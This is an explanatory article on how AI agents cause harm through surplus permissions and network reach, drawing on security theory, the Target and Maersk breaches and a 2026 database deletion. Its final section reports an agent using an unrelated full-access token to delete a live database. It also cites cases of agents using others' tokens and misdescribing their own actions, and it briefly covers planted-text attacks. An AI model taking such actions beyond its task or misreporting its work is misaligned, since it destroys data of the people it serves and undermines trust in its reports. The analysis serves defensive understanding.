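# How AI Agents Cause Harm Through Incidental Network Access

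## What an agent is assigned, what it is permitted and what it can reach

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, call services and work through many steps towards a goal. To do this it needs access to other computer systems, and it often gets more than its task requires. Some of this extra access comes from a password or key that opens too much, and some comes from the network the agent's machine is on. Incidental access is any permission or connection that an agent has but does not need for its task. With such access, a small mistake by the agent, or a small manipulation of it, can cause damage that nobody authorised.

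*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose only job is to summarise the open issues of one software repository, meaning the bugs and requests that people have filed there. It counts two read-only tools on that repository as all the job needs. Suppose the developer who set up the agent gave it a token left over from other work. A token is a string that grants access to whoever presents it, and this one allows reading, writing and deleting in every repository the developer owns. The agent then has write and delete access to all of those repositories, though it only needs to read the issues in one.

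Formal authority is what the owner of a system has assigned an agent to do, in this case summarise some issues. Permission is what a system lets the holder of a credential do, in this case change or delete any of the developer's repositories. Reach is everything an agent can affect through its permissions and whatever they lead to. If a change in one repository is automatically published to the company's website, the website is within the agent's reach, even though nobody assigned the agent to work on it and the token carries no permission for it.

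Gaps like these are common and predate AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a figure for automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, where 99.8% of 447,000 had more privilege than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents. According to the paper, the excess privilege persists because its holders mostly never use it. That is less reassuring with agents, because the paper also notes that they often choose an over-privileged tool when a less privileged one would do.

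### How an agent comes by its access

The program that calls an agent's language model runs on a computer under a user account, and it is usually allowed to do anything there that the account is allowed to do. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) describes the same arrangement with the card game Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file. On the operating systems of the day, it ran with all of the user's permissions, so it could have gone through the user's email and sold the contents without breaking any of the system's rules. Each operating system worked as specified, so Miller and Shapiro did not consider this a bug in the usual sense. They attributed the fault to the way of thinking about access on which the specification was based.

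What an agent can reach also depends on its credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a system who is asking. An agent may find one in a file on its machine, like the token in the PocketOS database deletion of April 2026, or hold one in memory that somebody supplied at the start of a session. A connected service, such as a mail or cloud account, may instead keep the credential and act on the agent's requests, so the agent never handles it. Agents tend to have many credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to load a broad set of tools and credentials before the first task arrives.

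An agent often uses a shared credential, meaning one that other people, programs or agents also use. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls the entity that receives authorisations a principal, and describes it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". If five agents share a credential and so act as one principal, the logs show only that principal acting, and an administrator who revokes the credential to stop one agent also cuts off the other four.

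Outbound access is a machine's ability to open connections to the internet or other networks, and an agent that can run commands on the machine normally has it too. Operators who want to prevent this put the agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program apart from other systems. But the agent can still reach other systems if the sandbox has outbound access or a route to even one shared server.

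Public bodies have only begun to work on this. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, its questions to industry include how organisations should issue, update and revoke an agent's credentials, and whether an agent's identity should persist or belong to a single task. In May CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released guidance on agents. The guidance attributes new risks, including privilege escalation, to agents' autonomy and interconnectedness.

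### Least privilege

The classic remedy for surplus access is least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their first reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies even when there is no attacker. They also argued that if fewer programs hold a privilege, there are fewer to audit after someone misuses it.

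A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, makes "no access" the starting point and requires a reason to grant each permission. Mistakes are then easier to catch, because they tend to produce refusals, which people notice quickly. If a system instead grants access except where a rule forbids it, a mistake lets somebody in, and normal use may never reveal it. The leftover token in the repository example is similarly hard to notice, because the summary comes out fine.

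Organisations mostly did not apply least privilege task by task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that nobody could set up a person's permissions afresh for every piece of work, so companies settled for assigning them by role, and an accountant holds an accountant's permissions all year. The paper argues that this compromise is no longer necessary for agents, because their tasks arrive as machine-readable text and software can work out a permission set when it assigns each task. An agent cannot misuse a credential that the system never issued, however capable or evasive it is.

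That is a strong reason for limiting access rather than relying on a model's good behaviour. But withholding a credential achieves little if the agent can get it another way, such as from a copy in a file it can read.

Choosing the right permissions is also difficult. *SkillScope* (2026) studies skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, and treats an action as over-privileged if the user's request does not authorize it or does not require it. Under this definition, collecting local files that contain secret keys can be proper for one request and excessive for another, so a fixed list of forbidden actions is not enough. The permissions an agent needs also change as new subgoals arise during a task, so an operator must either grant too much at the start or let the agent interrupt the work to ask for more.

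*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* splits the rule into levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires the tool it picks, which details it fills in (a recipient, a file path, an amount), how much data returns to the model, and how much authority it gives a sub-agent. The paper warns that it can be unclear which permissions a request needs, and that a manipulated prompt may be used to request broader permissions than the user intended.

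There is little dispute about the principle of least privilege. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it first among its principles for agents and advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to a persistent agent identity. But *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found only limited privilege management in current agents. One of them, IronClaw, uses four coarse permissions to control what its sandboxed tools may do.

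### The confused deputy

Whose access a program is using at a given moment is a separate question from how much access it has. A program can use the wrong party's access even when there is a good reason for every permission it holds.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers shared a compiler that translated their programs and, if they wished, wrote debugging output to a file they named. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, because Tymshare's engineers wanted it to record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there. It could, so the write went ahead and destroyed the billing information.

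Hardy looks for faulty code and finds none. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when somebody granted the licence. Making the compiler refuse particular file names would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. In Hardy's account, the underlying problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

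Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler writes to that file. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it. Like a capability, a token authorises whoever holds it. But Hardy's remedy also depends on the capability identifying a specific object, and a token for a whole account does not identify one.

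Agents can easily repeat the compiler's failure. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, the employee gets data that they could not have retrieved directly.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the name for a slightly different case, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads, and the text leads the agent to use its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. The request comes from a document instead of an employee, but in both cases the resource checks the agent's permission and nothing checks where the request came from.

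### From permission to reach

Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permission, which is what it may do directly, from its authority, which is what it can bring about. Their "authority" means reach and is unrelated to formal authority, which depends on what an owner has assigned.

In their example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not, but Alice may send Bob messages. If she sends him copies of the text, he can in effect read the file without either of them breaking a rule. What Bob can reach therefore depends on Alice's permissions to read the file and to message him, and on how she behaves.

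There are two ways to set an upper bound on what an agent can reach. The first uses only the arrangement of permissions and assumes that every party might do anything it is allowed to do, so the answer is either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The second also uses what is known about how some of the parties behave, which gives a tighter bound. If Alice is a short program that provably never forwards the file, Bob's "maybe" becomes a "no". Nobody can currently prove this about a language model, so if Alice is one, the first, more cautious bound is the one to plan with.

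Least privilege is therefore ambiguous. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant least permission or least authority, and think the difference is enormous. They compare two ordinary ways to copy a file on a Unix computer. In the first, the user gives the copying program two file names. The program must be able to open any file the user might name, so it needs all of the user's access. In the second, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes the open files to a program that needs no other access. Both methods produce the same copy. For the agent that summarises issues, the first method corresponds to giving it a repository's name and a token for the whole account, and the second to giving it a read-only connection to that one repository.

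The gap widens further when agents work with other agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent may have no access to sensitive data and still be able to approve someone else's access, and that its reach may depend on what other agents do under its influence. A reviewer who checks permissions one at a time can find each of them harmless and miss the harm they allow in combination.

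### What anyone can work out in advance

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can determine, for every system, whether the system's permissions and the rules for changing them could ever give a right to a user or program that should not have it.

Harrison and colleagues model access rights as a table. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user or a running process, each column stands for an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects or objects. A command leaks a right if it enters that right into a cell that did not have it. A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. Leaks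 in this sense are not bad in themselves, since sharing a file is one, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing the trusted subjects from the table before checking whether it is safe.

The proof shows that such a table can imitate any Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that mathematicians use to study what can be computed. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself, and so does the machine's current state. Each step of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old rights and enters new ones. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether that happens, so no algorithm can decide safety for all tables and rules. For at least one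 fixed set of rules, no algorithm can decide safety for every starting table.

Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and repaired two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects its main theorem. They also showed that it is undecidable whether a particular subject can ever get a particular right to a particular object, which is the form of the question an owner would most naturally ask.

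The answer changes under tighter rules. Within a year, *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gave a fast method for one restricted model, take-grant, in which subjects pass rights along existing links by a few fixed rules. *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop) surveys this and other restrictions.

| Rules for changing permissions | Can an algorithm decide safety? | Source |
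|---|---|---|
| Any commands | No | Harrison and colleagues |
| One elementary change per command | Yes | Harrison and colleagues |
| No creation of subjects or objects | Yes, but probably in exponential time | Harrison and colleagues |
| No deletion, two tests per command | No | Bishop |
| No deletion, one test per command | Yes | Bishop |
| Take-grant rules | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the graph | Bishop |

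Some of the positive results have limited practical use. Harrison and colleagues considered systems with one change per command unrealistic, and even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two changes. Miller and Shapiro complain that people misread the negative result as meaning that safety is never decidable. An owner can still choose rules that make it decidable. The simplest choice for an agent's task is to let nobody create accounts, issue tokens or grant access while the task runs. The table then stays fixed, and the owner only has to find out how far effects can travel along the permissions already in it.

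### A network of 100 machines

An agent's reach can be drawn as a graph. Each machine, account and service is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another wherever the first can connect to the second or act on it. The cautious upper limit on the agent's reach is every point it can get to by following arrows.

On a flat network, most machines can contact most others without passing a barrier. If 100 machines can all contact each other, each can open a connection to 99 others, for a total of 100 × 99 = 9,900 directed connections. Segmentation divides a network into parts with controlled crossings between them. Splitting the 100 machines into ten separate segments of ten limits each machine to nine others and reduces the total to 10 × 10 × 9 = 900. Lateral movement, the spread from one compromised machine or account to others in the same or a connected network, then ends at the edge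 of the segment.

Adding one shared service that accepts connections from every segment and can connect back to all of them creates 100 connections in and 100 out. The total rises to 1,100, a ninth of the flat network's, but every machine is again within two steps of every other.

| Arrangement | Directed connections | Other machines within one step | Other machines within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
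| Flat network | 9,900 | 99 | 99 |
| Ten separate segments | 900 | 9 | 9 |
| Ten segments and a shared service | 1,100 | 9 | 99 |

The number of connections is a poor measure of reach. An administrator could remove almost nine tenths of them and still leave every machine within reach of every other. Each connection is only a possible route, because connecting to a machine does not give control of it. A shared service that does one narrow thing and checks every request may pass nothing on. The separation between machines then depends entirely on that service, as it did on the package server that many agents shared in the July 2026 case of OpenAI's models and Hugging Face.

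Forbidding the service to open its own connections helps, but information can still pass through it. Bishop distinguishes the transfer of rights from the transfer of information. Under one of the rules for information, if one party can write to an object and another can read it, information can pass from the first to the second even if neither has any right over the other. This applies to machines in separate network segments that all write to and read from one server.

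A map of network connections also leaves out credentials. A token for a cloud account works from any machine with outbound access, in any network segment, so it needs its own arrow on the graph. Arrows into operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines, deserve the closest look because actions there can affect that equipment as well as data.

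### Who is behind the action

The same graph can serve for three threat models, which differ in where the harmful action originates and so in what would prevent it.

In some cases no outsider is involved, and the agent itself misreads its task or pursues its goal in a way its owner never had in mind. The damage can extend to anything the agent can reach. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote their principle of least privilege for this kind of accident, and narrower permissions directly limit the damage.

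In other cases an outsider uses the agent's access. *Delegation Without Trust* lists several ways this can happen. An attacker may steal a token from an agent or a tool and use it from somewhere else, and then the model's behaviour hardly matters because the model is no longer involved. Planted text may steer an agent that still holds its own credentials. An attacker may also compromise a sub-agent that received more authority than its subtask required. Narrow permissions limit the loss in all these cases, but a stolen token also needs to be revoked quickly, which is awkward if many agents share it.

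Finally, an attacker may run an agent against somebody else's systems. The agent may then be doing exactly what its operator assigned. What it can reach depends on the victim's network, the credentials left there, and the connections between the network's parts. Least privilege still matters, but it has to apply to the victim's accounts and machines, since the attacker has no reason to apply it to the agent.

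## Flat networks before AI agents: Target in 2013 and Maersk in 2017

Two large breaches from before AI agents show how far an intrusion can spread from limited access when a network has few internal barriers. In 2013, criminals used a refrigeration contractor's login details to reach the cash registers of Target, a US retail chain. In 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya entered the Danish shipping company Maersk through accounting software and disabled computers around the world. Neither breach involved AI, so AI cannot explain what they have in common with the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026.

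### Target: from a contractor's login to the tills

The main official account is *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff compiled from press reports and outside analyses while Target was still investigating. It is fairly reliable on how the intruders got in and what they took, but much less reliable on what happened in between.

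The contractor was Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration and air-conditioning firm in Sharpsburg, Pennsylvania. KrebsOnSecurity (2014), journalist Brian Krebs's website, first named the firm, relying on unnamed sources. A security expert at another retailer suggested that such contractors need remote access to maintain the systems that monitor store temperatures. Fazio denied doing any such monitoring for Target and said its connection was "exclusively for electronic billing, contract submission and project management".

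Senate Commerce Committee staff cite reports that the intruders emailed malware to Fazio and used it to steal the firm's credentials at least two months before the breach. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, might have prevented them from logging in with the stolen password alone. According to a former Target vendor manager, the company rarely required this of low-level contractors.

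KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported that Fazio's technicians used the credentials to connect to Target remotely. After the theft, the intruders had them too. John Mulligan, Target's chief financial officer, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intruder had stolen a vendor's credentials and used them to enter the system and put malware on the registers.

The intruders got in on about November 12, 2013. Between November 15 and 28 they tested card-stealing malware on a few registers, and by November 30 they had installed it on most of them. How they got from a billing system to the registers is unclear. A former member of Target's security team thought it likely that the billing portal was not fully isolated from the rest of the network. Krebs and the security firm Dell SecureWorks suggested that the intruders then moved through the network using a management program's default account. Both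 suggestions are inferences, and a joint investigation by US states did not settle the matter. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Conn. Leads $18.5M Settlement with Target Corporation over 2013 Data Breach* (2017) mentions only "weaknesses in Target's system".

There is better evidence that the network was flat. Days after the breach became public, Target hired consultants from Verizon to probe its systems. According to their confidential report, which Krebs obtained, they found "no controls limiting their access to any system", including the registers and servers in stores. After taking over a deli counter scale in one store, they could communicate directly with checkout registers in another. They also found a file of valid network credentials on several servers, and within a week they had cracked 472,308 of 547,470 passwords, or 86%.

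Target would neither confirm nor deny that the documents were authentic. If they are, they show that an intruder inside the network could have reached the tills, but not which route these intruders took. The evidence supports little more than KrebsOnSecurity's description of the consultants' findings as a "likely playbook" for the attack.

Target's external defences were stronger than its internal ones. In a separate test in February 2014, after Target had made improvements, the same consultants attacked from the internet and could not get into any of the systems they tested. A contractor's login bypasses such defences because it gives an outsider authorised access.

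Assessors had also certified in September 2013 that Target complied with the payment card industry's security standard. But as the Gartner analyst Avivah Litan told Krebs, the standard did not require a company to keep payment systems on a separate network, so the certificate did not show that Target's network was segmented.

Giving Fazio fewer permissions may not have been enough to protect Target. If Fazio's account opened only the billing system, it already satisfied least privilege on a narrow reading, and the problem was what the intruders could reach from there. Verizon's consultants recommended that only the employees who directly managed the most critical parts of the network should have access to them, which would have protected the tills whichever account the intruders had stolen.

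### The alerts and the losses

Target had a chance to stop the theft even without segmentation. Its antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server around November 28. A separate detection system sent urgent alerts about the same server on November 30 and on the night of December 2 to 3, as the intruders installed and updated the malware that carried data out. Target's security team did not react, and had not allowed the detection system to delete malware automatically.

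These details come from a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation that the Senate Commerce Committee staff relied on. The staff acknowledge that the alert had a generic name, and that people who saw frequent alarms may have thought it was false. But the first card data left the network on December 2, two days after the first urgent alert. If someone had acted on that alert, the intruders might have stolen nothing.

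The warning that Target acted on came from the US Department of Justice, which contacted the company on December 12. Target's officials testified that they had not known of the breach until then. On December 15 Target removed most of the malware, and the intruders lost their foothold.

The intruders had taken the details of about 40 million payment cards and up to 70 million customer records containing names, postal addresses, phone numbers or email addresses. At least 12 million people were in both groups, according to Mulligan's testimony as reported by Digital Transactions, a payments trade publication, so the total was at most about 98 million customers. Many accounts give 110 million because they add the two figures without subtracting the overlap. The states' investigation later put the figures at more than 41 million card accounts and contact information for more than 60 million customers.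 It also found that the intruders had reached a customer service database, which the Senate staff's account did not mention.

By January 2017, the breach had cost Target $292 million, or $202 million after insurance, according to its annual report (Target, 2017). That May, a settlement with 47 states and the District of Columbia required the company to segment cardholder data from the rest of its network.

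### Maersk: one accounting program and a worldwide network

Unlike the Target intruders, who spent weeks inside the network, NotPetya spread from machine to machine without anyone guiding it. It was disguised as ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but there was no way to recover an affected computer. Bekker (2018), in *Inside a Domain Controller Nightmare*, describes it as spreading extremely quickly and encrypting the records that computers need to start up. The usual view is that Russia designed it to attack Ukraine and that Maersk was collateral damage.

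Most of the public detail about Maersk comes from Andy Greenberg's article for WIRED, reposted as *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). Later accounts mostly quote or summarise it, so they add little independent confirmation.

In the Maersk case, the task was bookkeeping. Companies operating in Ukraine commonly filed their taxes with an accounting program called M.E.Doc, which Maersk reportedly had on a single computer in its Odessa office. The attackers took control of the program's update system and used it to distribute NotPetya. Almost all software has a similar connection, through which its maker can send new versions.

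After that first infection, NotPetya collected login details from the memory of each computer it infected and tried them on others. Administrator logins were the most useful because the same one often worked on many machines. NotPetya could also spread through a flaw in Windows on computers that lacked a security update, and it is uncertain how much each method contributed at Maersk. Segmentation would have limited both. Greenberg reported that some of Maersk's IT executives had warned in 2016 that the network wasn't segmented enough.

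The worst damage was to the domain controllers, the servers that hold a map of a company's network and determine which users may use which systems. Maersk had about 150. *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018) quotes Greenberg's explanation of why they had no separate backup. The controllers continually copied their data to one another, so any of them could in theory replace all the rest. This works well if a server breaks down in one office, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. The controllers also had to stay connected to copy their data, and the malware could spread over the same network.

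Maersk's staff found backups, between three and seven days old, of almost all the servers other than the domain controllers. They still needed a domain controller to rebuild the network.

One Maersk domain controller, in Ghana, had survived. A power cut had knocked it offline shortly before NotPetya struck, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history*. The recovery team in Maidenhead, England, needed its data, but the Ghana office's connection was so slow that sending several hundred gigabytes would have taken days, and none of the office's employees had a British visa. So one of them flew to Nigeria with a hard drive and handed it to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London, according to a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018).

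Because of a power cut, the Ghana server was the only domain controller that no other machine on the network could reach that day. A routine offline backup would have been just as unreachable, without depending on a power cut.

The usual figures for the rebuilding, about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, come from remarks by Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, at Davos in January 2018. The company estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million. Boing Boing puts the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

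### How far logins alone can carry an attack

Eight years before NotPetya, Microsoft researchers Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) measured how this kind of spread could work inside a large organisation. In *Heat-ray*, they called it an identity snowball attack. When someone logs in to a work computer, the computer usually keeps a kind of ticket that lets it act on that person's behalf without asking for the password again. An attacker who controls the computer can use the ticket too. If the person is an administrator on other computers, the attacker can take those over, wait for more people to log in and repeat the process, all while the login system works as designed.

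The researchers studied one unnamed organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts, using eight and a half days of records from March 2007. They drew a graph showing which machines and accounts could be reached from which others. For example, a machine had an arrow to every account that logged in to it, and an account had an arrow to every machine it administered. The graph had about 4.5 million arrows.

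They then picked 1,000 machines at random from those that at least one person had logged in to, and followed the arrows from each. From 981 of them, an attacker could compromise more than 1,000 other machines.

That calculation assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, so an attacker who waits will eventually get every ticket. Dunagan and colleagues also tried the assumption most favourable to the defender, that each ticket vanishes immediately and no login is repeated after the period they observed. In the median case, an attacker could still compromise over 700 machines within a day and over 1,000 within four days.

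Their system, Heat-ray, looks for the arrows whose removal would do most to break up the graph. It proposes changes to an administrator, learns from which ones the administrator accepts, and proposes more. The researchers ran ten rounds, judging the proposals themselves by guidelines based on their work with the organisation's administrators. They accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals. On the revised graph, only 41 of 1,000 randomly chosen machines could still lead to more than 1,000 others, 96% fewer than before.

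The reduction took many changes, but reviewing them took less than three hours. The first round made only 78 changes and more than halved the number of dangerous starting points.

The changes were mostly mundane. Some machines gave administrator rights to groups with thousands of members, perhaps because someone in the group had once needed to give a demonstration and nobody had yet chosen the presenter. Some automated scripts used a powerful account to log in to many machines, which exposed the account on every one of them. Many administrators logged in directly to machines they could have managed from their own desks.

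The researchers compared Heat-ray with simpler rules that look at one group or account at a time:

| Changes to the organisation's permissions and logins | Starting machines, out of 1,000, that could still lead to over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Heat-ray, one round | 453 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |
| Remove administrator rights from the groups with the most members and machines | over 503 |
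| Limit the most exposed powerful accounts to one machine each | over 776 |
| Both of these simpler rules | over 240 |

The rule about groups removed administrator rights from 167 groups, slightly more than the 160 that Heat-ray picked out, but used alone, it left far more of the danger in place. Much of Heat-ray's advantage came from changing both groups and logins, but even the two simpler rules together left about six times as many dangerous starting points as Heat-ray did. The most dangerous permissions are hard to find by reviewing them one at a time, because the danger depends on where each permission leads.

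The 96% figure was calculated from a map of only one organisation, and it measures the number of machines from which a very large attack could start, not how much damage an attack would do. The map also left out software flaws, so the changes would not have closed NotPetya's other route. Dunagan and colleagues doubted that anyone could reduce the 41 to zero, since accounts with important administrative duties have to log in somewhere.

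The researchers expected many other organisations to be similarly exposed. Granting extra rights is often the easiest way to get a job done on Windows, and large organisations had no tools to show them the combined effect of many individually reasonable decisions. In 2009 the researchers knew of no such attack on a large company's internal network.

### How common poor segmentation still is

Flat networks were still a problem years after both breaches. In October 2023, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) listed lack of segmentation among the ten most common misconfigurations their teams had found in large organisations' networks. They warned that without segmentation, an intruder who compromises one resource can move across many systems "uncontested".

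The two agencies based their findings on work across the military, civilian government and private companies. CISA's vulnerability assessment teams alone had examined more than 1,000 network enclaves. But the list is unranked and does not give the share of networks with each fault. The networks were also not a random sample, and many ran Windows. The list supports the claim that poor segmentation was widespread in 2023, including at organisations with mature security, but not any particular percentage.

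Several other items on the list resemble problems studied in Heat-ray. The agencies describe "privilege creep", in which accounts gather unnecessary rights as an organisation grows and staff change roles. They also warn that an intruder on a compromised machine can steal the credentials of any administrator logged in there. In one assessment, a team tricked a user whose account had administrator permissions, and gained control of the organisation's whole domain in less than a business day.

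Some printers and scanners are also a risk because they store the login of a privileged account so that people can send scanned documents to a shared drive. An intruder who gets into the device can use that login to move through the network. This incidental access is much like the access an agent gets from a leftover token, and few people would think to check these devices for it.

The agencies' teams also often got into operational technology networks whose owners had assured them there was no connection to the office network. The teams found special-purpose, forgotten or accidental connections.

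## A token left in a file: the PocketOS database deletion, April 2026

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The company's agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. To delete the database, it used a stored credential it had found, which gave far more access than its owner realised.

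The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The hosting company, Railway, gave its side a few days later in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on how the deletion happened, but not on the state of the backups or on whether PocketOS could have used a token with narrower permissions.

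### The deletion and the recovery

On Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the software where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but according to Crane it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the block of storage that holds a database on Railway's servers. It needed a token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job.

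Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains for PocketOS's services, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account, including the ability to delete storage. The agent was authorized to work on test software, a task that required neither changing domains nor deleting storage, so this was a very clear case of incidental access. Neither account of the incident mentions anyone else using the token. Railway's system handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from a person or an automated script.

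One request deleted the live database in nine seconds, along with the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. PocketOS's newest separate backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Nothing interrupted the deletion, but Railway turned out to have copies of the data. Crane announced on Sunday that the data was back, and said that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored it within 30 minutes of finding out (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

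According to Crane's post, PocketOS had waited 30 hours without learning whether Railway could recover the data. By then it had already restored the three-month-old backup, and its customers were working again with large gaps in their records. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) instead describes an outage of more than 30 hours.

| Point | Crane | Railway |
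|---|---|---|
| What the agent was doing | A routine job in the test environment | Fixing "something unrelated" to the database |
| Where the token came from | An unrelated file | The user's machine |
| What the token was for | Managing web domains | Does not say, but agrees it had more access than the work required |
| How the deletion ran | At once, with no confirmation | At once, with no way to undo it |
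| What happened to the attached backups | Deleted with the volume | They looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps offsite copies |
| Whether narrower tokens existed | No | Yes |

Crane is therefore the only source for the task, the token's purpose and the nine-second figure. Railway confirmed that the agent found the token on the machine, that the token covered the whole account, and that the deletion took effect immediately. These are the most important details for the question of access.

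Crane and Abdelwahab are each partly right about the tokens. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that a customer could limit a token to one workspace or one project, and within a project to one environment. But these limits don't restrict which operations a token can perform within its scope. The only option Abdelwahab describes as having granular permissions is a login system meant for outside applications. Even if Crane had confined a token for managing the live site's domains to one project, it might still have been able to delete that project's live database.

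### The agent's "confession"

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. This reply made the headlines, and Landymore noted in Futurism that Crane's account relies heavily on it.

The agent's answer is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model composes such an answer afterwards from the text of the session and the question, so the answer may fit the record without describing what produced the earlier action. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can be sycophantic. A sycophantic model would probably apologise to an aggrieved user whatever had gone wrong. Another agent apologised in September 2026 after deleting 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported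 in *'I broke something'*.

Testing has also shown that this model can misdescribe its own session. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, describes a case in which a tool gave 492 as the answer to a math problem. The correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Researchers traced the model's computation and found that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and that this earlier result had overridden the tool's. If a model can misreport a number that is in the record, its account of its own motives deserves even less trust.

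The one rule that the confession quotes at length also doesn't quite cover what the agent did. It forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Crane says PocketOS had its own safety rules for the project, but the post doesn't include them, so readers can't check which ones the agent broke.

The agent's actions are much better established than its reasons. Anthropic relies on the same distinction in a tool that automatically reviews actions proposed by its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the tool sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but none of the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

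### Whose fault it was

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, and thought Railway's failures were arguably worse. PocketOS had paid for the most capable model on offer and written safety rules into the project, as the vendors advised. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop an agent from damaging live systems. According to the post, Crane would never have stored the token if Railway had made clear what the token could do.

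Still, the token belonged to PocketOS, which also chose to rely on backups stored with the data. A commenter in sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, thought that anyone who didn't leave a live key "in a random file" should be fine. That is a bit glib, since a developer who believes a key only manages domains has little reason to guard it closely. Crane's account also leaves out which approval setting the agent was using, which is a more serious gap. Someone may have clicked "approve" on the deletion, or PocketOS may have let the agent run commands without asking.

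The model's behaviour was not very surprising. Anthropic's system card, published two months before the deletion, describes two similar episodes from the company's own trials. In one, the model needed to log in to GitHub and, instead of asking the user, found and used a token it had recognised as somebody else's. In the other, it found a token for the messaging service Slack and posted in a public channel from its user's account. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published a month before the deletion, describes an agent that met a login error and began searching for other tokens. It also warns of agents that mistake a shared resource for a test one. PocketOS's agent did both, if the confession is accurate.

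Yet the same system card reports that Opus 4.6 was more cautious than its predecessor about destructive actions in a set of over a hundred coding scenarios, which included deleting data volumes. So Crane's choice of model was reasonable and may well have made this kind of accident less likely, but it didn't limit the damage if one happened.

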